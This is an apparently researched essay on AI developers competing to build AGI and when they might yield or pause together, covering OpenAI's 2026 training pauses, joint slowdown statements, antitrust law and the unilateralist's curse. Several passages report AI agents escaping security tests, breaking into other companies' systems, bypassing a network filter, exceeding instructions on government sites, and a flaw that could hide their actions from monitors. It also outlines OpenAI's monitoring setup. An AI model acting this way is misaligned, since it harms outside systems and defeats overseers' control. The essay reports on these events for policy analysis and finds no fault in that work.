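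If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Because of the last condition, two companies with this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's block 60 per cent. OpenAI could go down to 61 per cent, but the rival could not then cite OpenAI's cut to go lower, since it would already be the less protective of the two. But if a third company blocked nothing, both could cut their safeguards almost to zero, unless they judged that this would add meaningfully to the overall risk.

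Anthropic had put a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. Both exceptions concern careless rivals, and neither gives a developer a reason to slow down for a careful one. OpenAI's 2025 rule lets the company's safety depend, within limits, on what its rivals do, but Altman has since told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that no company should allow this, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

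### Asking for a way to slow together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If that happens, each better model would speed up work on the next, so a lead of a few weeks could become much more valuable, and a developer would then lose more by pausing alone.

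On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

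They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

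One early count found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The low percentages don't show that most employees disagreed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and had little time to reach everyone else.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with quite different opinions could sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought that humanity's survival depended on a coordinated slowdown.

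Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, complained that the statement was too soft. Its signatories wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, and he thought neither would restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. That defence is fair if the aim was to get governments to start preparing, but the ambiguity also makes the signatures weak evidence of what anyone would give up. If every developer slowed by the same amount, they would stay in roughly the same order, so an employee who badly wanted their own company to win could support that without hesitation.

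### What OpenAI stopped in August

By then OpenAI had begun to slow down on its own. In July its models had escaped from a security test and broken into other companies' systems. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had hacking abilities at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework therefore required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

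In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. A significant number of other jobs involving Astra were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

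OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine what the model has done. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff have another 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work.

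OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is much less than 20 per cent of all its computing power. Monitoring would add 2 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs if the monitored models used a tenth of the total, and 10 per cent if they used half. OpenAI had not disclosed the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

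OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". He also expected OpenAI to keep releasing models in the near term, because the pause affected later ones. The slowdown did not keep the company's next main product, Astra, from customers for long. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing that the model's hacking abilities might be Critical.

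Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than delaying it for a fixed period. The hold on OpenAI's largest run came closer to this than the two-week halt, because OpenAI had set no end date for the hold. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said its length would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

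OpenAI made its requirements stricter when it thought the danger had grown, as one would hope from a company that took the framework seriously. Competitors were also releasing powerful models, but OpenAI did not use its exception for careless rivals to justify going faster.

### Anthropic's reasons for carrying on

A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down. The Next Web reported that the company cited a 186-page report on its models' risks and said a pause on the most capable ones was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Axios remarked that the two companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been more openly cautious.

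Anthropic's position was consistent with its request in June, because a company can want a way for everyone to pause and still believe it is too early to use it. Anthropic usually argues against pausing alone because a less careful developer would take its place, but in August it claimed that its own work was safe enough to continue. If that was right, a pause would have done little for safety and put the company somewhat behind its competitors. But Anthropic was judging itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI had been more careful or had more to fix.

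Anthropic may have slowed some of its work anyway. Beijing Business Today (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had also escaped from outside evaluators' tests. Anthropic then reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. The article gives no dates for these steps, so they may have come after Anthropic said that it had no need to slow down.

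Whatever Anthropic was doing internally, it had publicly declined to slow down. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after that, and it must have known that it could lose ground to its closest rival in particular.

### The pause in September

In September Pachocki argued in his essay "An Alien Mind" that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, interprets Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back alone when necessary but could not solve the problem alone. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view, a week later, that safety rather than business pressure must set the company's speed.

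Pachocki also thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems", which could protect people from other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. It isn't necessarily circular if the defences arrive before the attacks, but OpenAI may not have to be the one to build them. Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos to help them secure their software. If a careful rival will share its best defensive tools, people can use them while OpenAI waits.

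OpenAI soon had to slow down again. On 20 September, according to Beijing Business Today, an AI agent in a test environment got around a network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. On 25 September the company announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

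KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement. Since the escape was on 20 September, the pause cannot have lasted more than eleven days. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September, which is probably a slip for the 20th.) During the pause, OpenAI cut off its training systems from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company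 fixed. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more work on alignment, so it lost progress on that run as well as the time spent waiting.

OpenAI was still relying largely on its own judgement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. The groups had found several weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

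OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it resumed training. If rivals first learned of the restart then, they could not tell during those weeks whether OpenAI was still waiting. This matters if a pause is meant to encourage others to slow down, because rivals can respond only to restraint they can see, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Why an agreement to slow could be illegal

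OpenAI and Anthropic could have avoided losing ground to each other by agreeing to pause together, but American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to limit what they produce, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering whether it did any good. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, their subscribers would wait longer for better products while paying the same price. A judge might see little difference between that and two oil companies agreeing to pump less. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

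A concern for safety is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and left that argument to Congress. Developers who defended a private slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

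Some kinds of slowdown carry far less legal risk than a private pact between competitors. A company can pause by itself, and a rival can decide to pause in response, provided the two have not agreed to do so. Competitors can also jointly ask the government for a rule that would restrict them all. "Pacing the Frontier" was much safer for this reason, although Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed it, still listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

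Amodei and Altman disagreed about how serious an obstacle antitrust law was. The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different work in mind. Two developers can usually publish safety research together or warn each other about a security flaw with little risk of breaking the law. A coordinated slowdown would require them to discuss when each would train its next model, and for that they would need much more legal protection.

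On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In August, however, OpenAI halted some training while Anthropic said that it had no need to, which counts against the claim that they had agreed to slow down.

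The suit could still discourage cooperation. Public statements can help to prove an agreement, especially when one company offers to slow down if others do and its rivals respond. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a chief executive not to make such an offer, even though it is one of the best ways for a developer to find out whether its rivals are willing to stop.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined how cooperation between AI developers could conflict with competition law, mainly in Europe, and considered OpenAI's promise to assist a rival as one example. Hua and Belfield thought that developers could reduce the risk by designing their cooperation with the law in mind. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, the other developers are told and pause related work, and they all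 resume only after taking adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett recognised that a private agreement to do this might break antitrust law. They also described a version in which the law would require the pause, which would largely avoid the problem.

In August, OpenAI found that a model might be dangerous, slowed down and said so publicly, which resembled the first half of this scheme. The second half did not follow, because no other developer had to stop.

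Congress could create an antitrust exemption, but a broad one might let the largest companies agree on prices or keep out newcomers in the name of safety. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which conversations are safe, but customers could still sue.

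### Perplexity as a common measure

Any shared limit needs a way to tell when a model has reached it. On 22 November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely answers. If the probability rises to one-half, perplexity falls to 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

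OpenAI published perplexity scores for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for the newest. Standard perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these scores must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Over this seemingly small improvement, the models progressed from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results in mathematics.

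A developer can measure perplexity during the first stage of training, before it has turned the model into a useful assistant. Other developers could therefore learn that a dangerous model was being developed before the model could do much damage. To compare scores, they would need to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. They would also need a common unit, since different models divide text into pieces of different sizes.

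Limits based on perplexity alone would miss some gains in capability. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had halted in August, can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki therefore proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He also wanted developers to agree on common tests and to check one another's safety claims. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

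### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Eight days later OpenAI published its proposal for shared standards, written by Altman and Brockman. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities.
2. They use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold.
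3. A developer at a threshold must show that it has adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concentrate on how well people can monitor the model.
4. The limits rise as people become more capable and more confident in the safeguards.

According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Altman and Brockman say that even a perfectly aligned system could be "beyond our control" if it was vastly beyond people's understanding. A limit on intelligence may therefore be necessary even if developers can align AI with human wishes.

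They left open where the thresholds should be and what a developer would have to show to pass one. Someone would also have to judge the evidence. Rivals have the expertise, but a developer would gain from the delay if it failed a competitor's model, and two developers could pass each other's models as a favour. An independent body would be a better judge if it had the staff and access to unreleased models. The developers would also need a plan for a company that refused to take part, because it could overtake everyone waiting at a threshold.

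OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and said its own pauses had hurt it competitively. But it also made a promise that does not depend on anyone else. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment.

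Such a developer could accept that superintelligence might never arrive and still be unwilling to let a careful rival build it first. OpenAI had promised in the Charter to accept a rival's success. The November proposal concerns how anyone should proceed, regardless of who is ahead.

### Anthropic's delay and the choice of rule

Anthropic announced a slowdown on the same day. Amodei wrote that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that no particular security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had said three months earlier that it had no need to slow down. Its planned delay was longer than OpenAI's two training pauses combined.

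Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. He wanted to prevent a new model from immediately improving the next one, and to give people time to study it. The wait would hinder Anthropic's research only modestly, because its researchers could keep using older models. Amodei conceded that 14 days was much shorter than the waiting period of more than 60 days he discussed elsewhere in the essay.

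Reece thinks Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, and that Altman and Brockman are more worried about how much smarter than people it becomes. The two concerns lead to rules that affect competition differently. If every developer must move at half speed, a three-month lead becomes a six-month lead, although the leader's model is no further ahead in ability. If everyone must stop at the same level of ability, followers can catch up while the leader waits.

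Suppose the leader reaches a threshold in March and a follower reaches it in June, and each needs six months to prove that its safeguards work. The leader can continue in September and the follower in December, so the leader keeps its three-month lead. But if the leader shares its safety methods and the follower can use them at once, both may continue in September, and the leader would lose its lead. A developer that only wanted AI to go well would share the methods anyway, but one that wanted to win would be tempted to prove its own model safe and keep the proof to itself.

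In public rankings, Anthropic was ahead and OpenAI second when they made these proposals. A limit on speed suited Anthropic because it would help preserve its lead, while a limit on capability suited OpenAI because it would help it catch up. This doesn't prove selfish motives, since each company also gave reasons unrelated to its position, and the rankings left out unreleased models. But we can learn little about whether a developer could accept losing from its support for a rule that helps it compete.

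### Unreleased models and a joint warning

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

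Anthropic was right about this. An internal model can still escape or deceive the people testing it, and its developer can use it to build a better one. Kahn reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked. A company that used its best model for research but withheld it from customers would give up some income but might move further ahead, and its rivals might not notice until much later. Amodei's 14-day rule therefore addresses a danger that a delayed release does not, even though 14 days is short.

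The two companies did cooperate on something more limited. On 5 December, they announced in a "rare joint statement" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had discovered the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the American government (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They also promised to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

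Keeping the details secret protected people who still relied on the old cryptography, and a joint statement made it less likely that either company would reveal too much to claim the credit. But neither had to give the other a better model, a customer or any computing power. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be easiest when, as here, neither side had to give up much.

The companies also used the statement to defend continued research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They were discussing cryptography, where finding a weakness early gives people time to replace the system. But the reasoning is similar to the argument that AGI is coming anyway, and the statement appeared five days after both companies had called for limits on AI development.

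### How much ground the pauses gave up

A pause for safety is weak evidence that a developer could accept another's success. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even a leader that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster will use its lead to take precautions, because it does not want to cause a disaster itself. OpenAI had other selfish reasons to stop. It could hardly sell AI agents to businesses if its agents kept breaking into other companies' systems.

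OpenAI's decision to keep its largest run on hold after Anthropic had declined to slow down is better evidence. A company unwilling to lose any ground would have found a reason to resume. Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks without a promise from OpenAI to wait, so it too accepted the risk that a rival would gain time on it.

They gave up little, however. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about three weeks in total, not counting the large run it kept on hold, and it released Astra between them. Both companies kept selling their existing models. The Charter's condition for stopping was that another developer was close to AGI and could be trusted with it. Neither company stopped for that reason, and neither lent the other researchers or computers to help it finish. An agreement to stop and help would also have been legally riskier than a joint slowdown, since it would have removed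 a competitor altogether.

The shared thresholds could require a much greater sacrifice. If Anthropic proved its safeguards first, OpenAI would have to wait while its rival moved ahead, perhaps all the way to AGI. A company that followed the rule then would be letting a careful rival win, whether or not it had promised to. As of early December, the developers had not agreed on a first threshold.

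## Arguments over whether the two aims fit together

A developer can try to build AGI first and be willing to see someone else do it without contradicting itself, but that doesn't mean others should rely on it to stand aside. Whether they should depends on who at the developer would decide, what those people would lose by yielding and how far they can trust their own judgement. A company that never yields may have had consistent aims but failed to act on one of them.

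### Competing now and yielding later

A developer can rank its own safe AGI first, a rival's safe AGI close behind, and a disaster far below both. It then has reason to compete, but also to stop once a careful rival is likely to succeed and competing would only add danger. Similarly, a political candidate can campaign hard because she thinks she would govern best, and still concede to an opponent she considers decent.

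The comparison with elections makes the two aims look a little more compatible than they are. A hard campaign seldom makes the winner worse at governing, but a race can make AGI more dangerous whoever builds it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. If four generations remain before AGI and a race cuts researchers' time with each from a year to six months, a runner-up that yields after the third can restore at most the six months missing from the fourth, not the eighteen already lost.

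The two aims can therefore conflict long before there is a rival to yield to. This doesn't make them inconsistent, but anyone who sincerely holds both has to limit how they compete and weigh the harm competing does.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went on to co-write Anthropic's constitution, publicly explained his decision to join the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). He put the chance that the technology Anthropic was building would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he accepted that the company made the race worse. He still thought it did more good than harm, because a frontier developer is unusually well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to set an example in testing for it. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if no one else did, and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that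 it would publish. His position is consistent, but it rests partly on comparing today's industry with an imagined one without Anthropic, and he admitted he was less sure of the result than he would like.

### When each developer judges for itself

Under the Charter, OpenAI would apparently decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough, although it would lose a great deal by saying yes. Self-interest is only part of the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even people who care only about the common good will act too often if each decides alone.

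In their model, each of N agents can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the step is really harmful and each agent has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With three agents, at least one does so 40 per cent of the time, and with five, 58 per cent. As the group grows, the average of the agents' estimates tends to become more accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which becomes less accurate.

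If three developers ought to leave AGI to a fourth, more careful one, and each considers the evidence honestly and separately, the same numbers give a 40 per cent chance that at least one carries on. The other two may then reconsider, since they now have a less careful rival to worry about. If each developer also overrates the value of its own work by 0.5, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Tan calls this kind of belief in one's own superior safety the "unilateralist's curse", although Bostrom and his colleagues showed that the curse arises without such bias.

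The reverse problem arises when a plan needs everyone's consent. A single developer that wrongly thinks a joint pause would do harm can block it, much as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Microsoft, as an investor, could likewise veto OpenAI's mergers.

The formula assumes that the agents make independent errors. Frontier developers hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so they may often make the same errors. If so, another developer would add less risk, but its second opinion would also be less useful.

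Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for example by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. If both the true values and the errors follow a standard bell curve, each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. A developer could adopt such a rule without speaking to its rivals, but the rule would achieve little if they still acted on any estimate above zero.

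Another way is to let the group decide, for example by a majority vote among those able to act. But people who thought building AGI was a bad idea mostly didn't start companies to build it, so a vote among frontier developers would favour going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem in general terms and discuss giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

Scientists have deferred to a group before. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. This precedent is encouraging, but none of the microbiologists risked losing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars by waiting.

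*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects that acting alone has usually turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history overall. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that a bias towards acting alone helped.

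The objection is a good defence of whistleblowers at AI companies, but a weaker defence of building AGI, because a mistake with AGI might be irreversible. Even smaller mistakes can be hard to undo. In 1859 an Australian landowner imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A more practical remedy is to take the decision away from the competitor, either by appointing an outside assessor or by fixing the criteria before anyone knows whom they will favour. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy, described the difficulty of fixing criteria in an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's essay. He said he could not "draw a line in the sand" at a particular level of capability. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his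 decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or just make them laugh.

This is a fair objection to a numerical threshold, but developers could still agree in advance on who will decide. An outside assessor can use discretion just as Karnofsky would, without owning shares in the company.

However, accurate assessments could also be dangerous. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while AGI is still distant, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take its time. But near the end, a developer that learns its rival is about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The same report could therefore lead one developer to concede and another to speed up. Tan would combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, so that the loser has less reason to rush.

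### Why yielding becomes more expensive

Promising to yield is easy when AGI is far away. As it gets closer, investors will pay more for the companies that might build it, so a company is likely to give up the most money by yielding just when a rival meets the condition for it. Any money the company still owes for computing power is a real obstacle to yielding. What it has already spent should not affect its decision, though people find such losses hard to ignore.

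Employees with shares face the same problem. Carlsmith acknowledged that they could lose "a lot of money" if Anthropic dropped out of the race. He still planned to accept shares, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and freedom, but intended to keep the decision under review. In the comments on his essay, an Anthropic employee said that owning shares had almost no effect on what they argued for at work. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

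Promising to give the shares away does not remove the conflict. According to one employee, Anthropic matches donations by its earlier staff three to one, on up to half of their shares. Someone who pledged shares worth $1 million would therefore direct $4 million to charity, and the charities would lose most of that if the company yielded and its shares collapsed. An employee who plans to donate shares can therefore have as much reason to protect their price as one who plans to keep them. Paying safety staff in cash, which Carlsmith also discussed, would help more, but the founders and investors would still have shares.

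A binding contract could hold a company to a promise that its later managers regretted. Developers would be most likely to sign one early, while each still thought it might be the one to benefit. The penalty would have to be very large. If competing were worth $300 billion more to shareholders than yielding, and breaking the contract cost $20 billion, directors who cared only about shareholders would pay the $20 billion. The bond that Tan proposes would at least be easy to collect, because an independent custodian would hold the money before deployment.

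A nonprofit that controls an AI company could put its mission before the profits of the company's owners. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists a requirement for a majority of independent directors among the safeguards that remained after OpenAI's restructuring. But independent directors may worry about the value of the nonprofit's OpenAI shares. The nonprofit would be better able to accept another developer's success if it gradually sold those shares and kept its power to appoint the company's directors.

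Investors would also resist less if they owned part of the rival. Suppose two developers are worth $100 billion each, and when one yields, its value falls to $20 billion and the other's rises to $160 billion. An investor in only the yielding company would lose 80 per cent, while one with equal amounts in both would lose 10 per cent. Google is in a somewhat similar position, since it competes with Anthropic and has invested in it. Competition authorities dislike such holdings because they weaken a company's desire to beat its rival. That effect would help here, though it would not make anyone trust a careless rival.

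### If we don't build it, someone else will

Almost any developer can use the counterfactual argument. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, notes that the "they" who will otherwise build AGI can be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. Each lab that acts on the argument becomes one of the rivals that other labs cite.

The argument also needs more than the belief that AGI is coming. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Musk as saying that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. He thought it would probably be good for humanity, but said he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. That may explain why he takes part, but it is no reason to think that his taking part makes the world safer.

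The physicist Joseph Rotblat had a much better reason to join a race, and later changed his mind. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. By the time he left the Manhattan Project, it could continue without him. Bostrom and colleagues write that he left after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively.

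Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the argument as it applies to countries, mainly the United States and China. They begin with the usual case for racing, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower two of the payoffs. A race between both sides is worth less because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war. Racing alone is worth less because others could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so its dominance may not last.

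| What happens | Your payoff in the case for racing | Your payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with the new payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that your rival is less likely to race if you hold back. Let a be the chance that it races if you do, and b the chance that it races if you don't. Racing is then worth 3 − 2a to you and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so you should hold back if

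b < 2a/3

If your rival would race with probability 0.9 when you do, your restraint must bring that below 0.6, which is two-thirds of 0.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the two-thirds threshold is an illustration. They consider a rival that is certain to race unrealistic, and take no position on how to respond to one.

AI companies react when a rival speeds up, as Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT. There is less evidence that they slow down when a rival does. Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI's pause in August 2026, then delayed its own next model in November. Companies also differ from countries because a government can impose the same rules on all those within its borders. A company may therefore do more good by asking for such rules than by racing or holding back.

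In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that races could lose, provoke a war or help create an AI that escapes human control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let America spend some of its advantage on safety. Rendall et al. reply that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that the winner might not care enough about safety to slow down.

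War is a less direct concern for a company, but the doubt about the winner's intentions still applies. Anthropic has promised to use a significant lead to reduce catastrophic risks, and Aschenbrenner could not point to a comparable promise from the American government. However, a lead helps only if the followers do not speed up in response, and a company that works hard to get ahead makes them more likely to do so.

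People who want a careful lab in front have two good replies. The first is that some rivals may be determined to race whatever anyone else does, as Karnofsky believes, in which case holding back achieves little. The second is that a careful lab could still make a large difference if the odds of a good outcome are close to even. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Karnofsky thinks people are handling AGI about as badly as possible, yet gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if they stay reckless.

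The other reply is that a careful lab can make its rivals safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that if one country learns how to align AI and shares the method, others will probably adopt it, because nobody wants a rival to lose control. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A lab near the frontier is well placed to discover such a method, but it can share the method without being first to build AGI.

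### Whether any one developer should win

Some people think it would be a mistake to yield to a single rival, however careful. Even if its AGI worked as intended, the company could use it to dominate everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce dictators inside the United States. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose such risks on everyone. In his statement of OpenAI's principles, Altman says a future in which power is spread among people is much better than one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence.

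A rival's good intentions offer only limited protection, because its leaders may leave or a government may take it over. Stopping work to assist that rival would give it even more researchers and computers, and would remove a competitor that could check its safety claims and offer customers an alternative. These are serious reasons not to yield, and better safety tests would not remove them.

The usual reply is that developers rush more when they have more competitors. More competitors also means more developers deciding separately what is safe, which raises the chance that one of them underestimates the risk and goes ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

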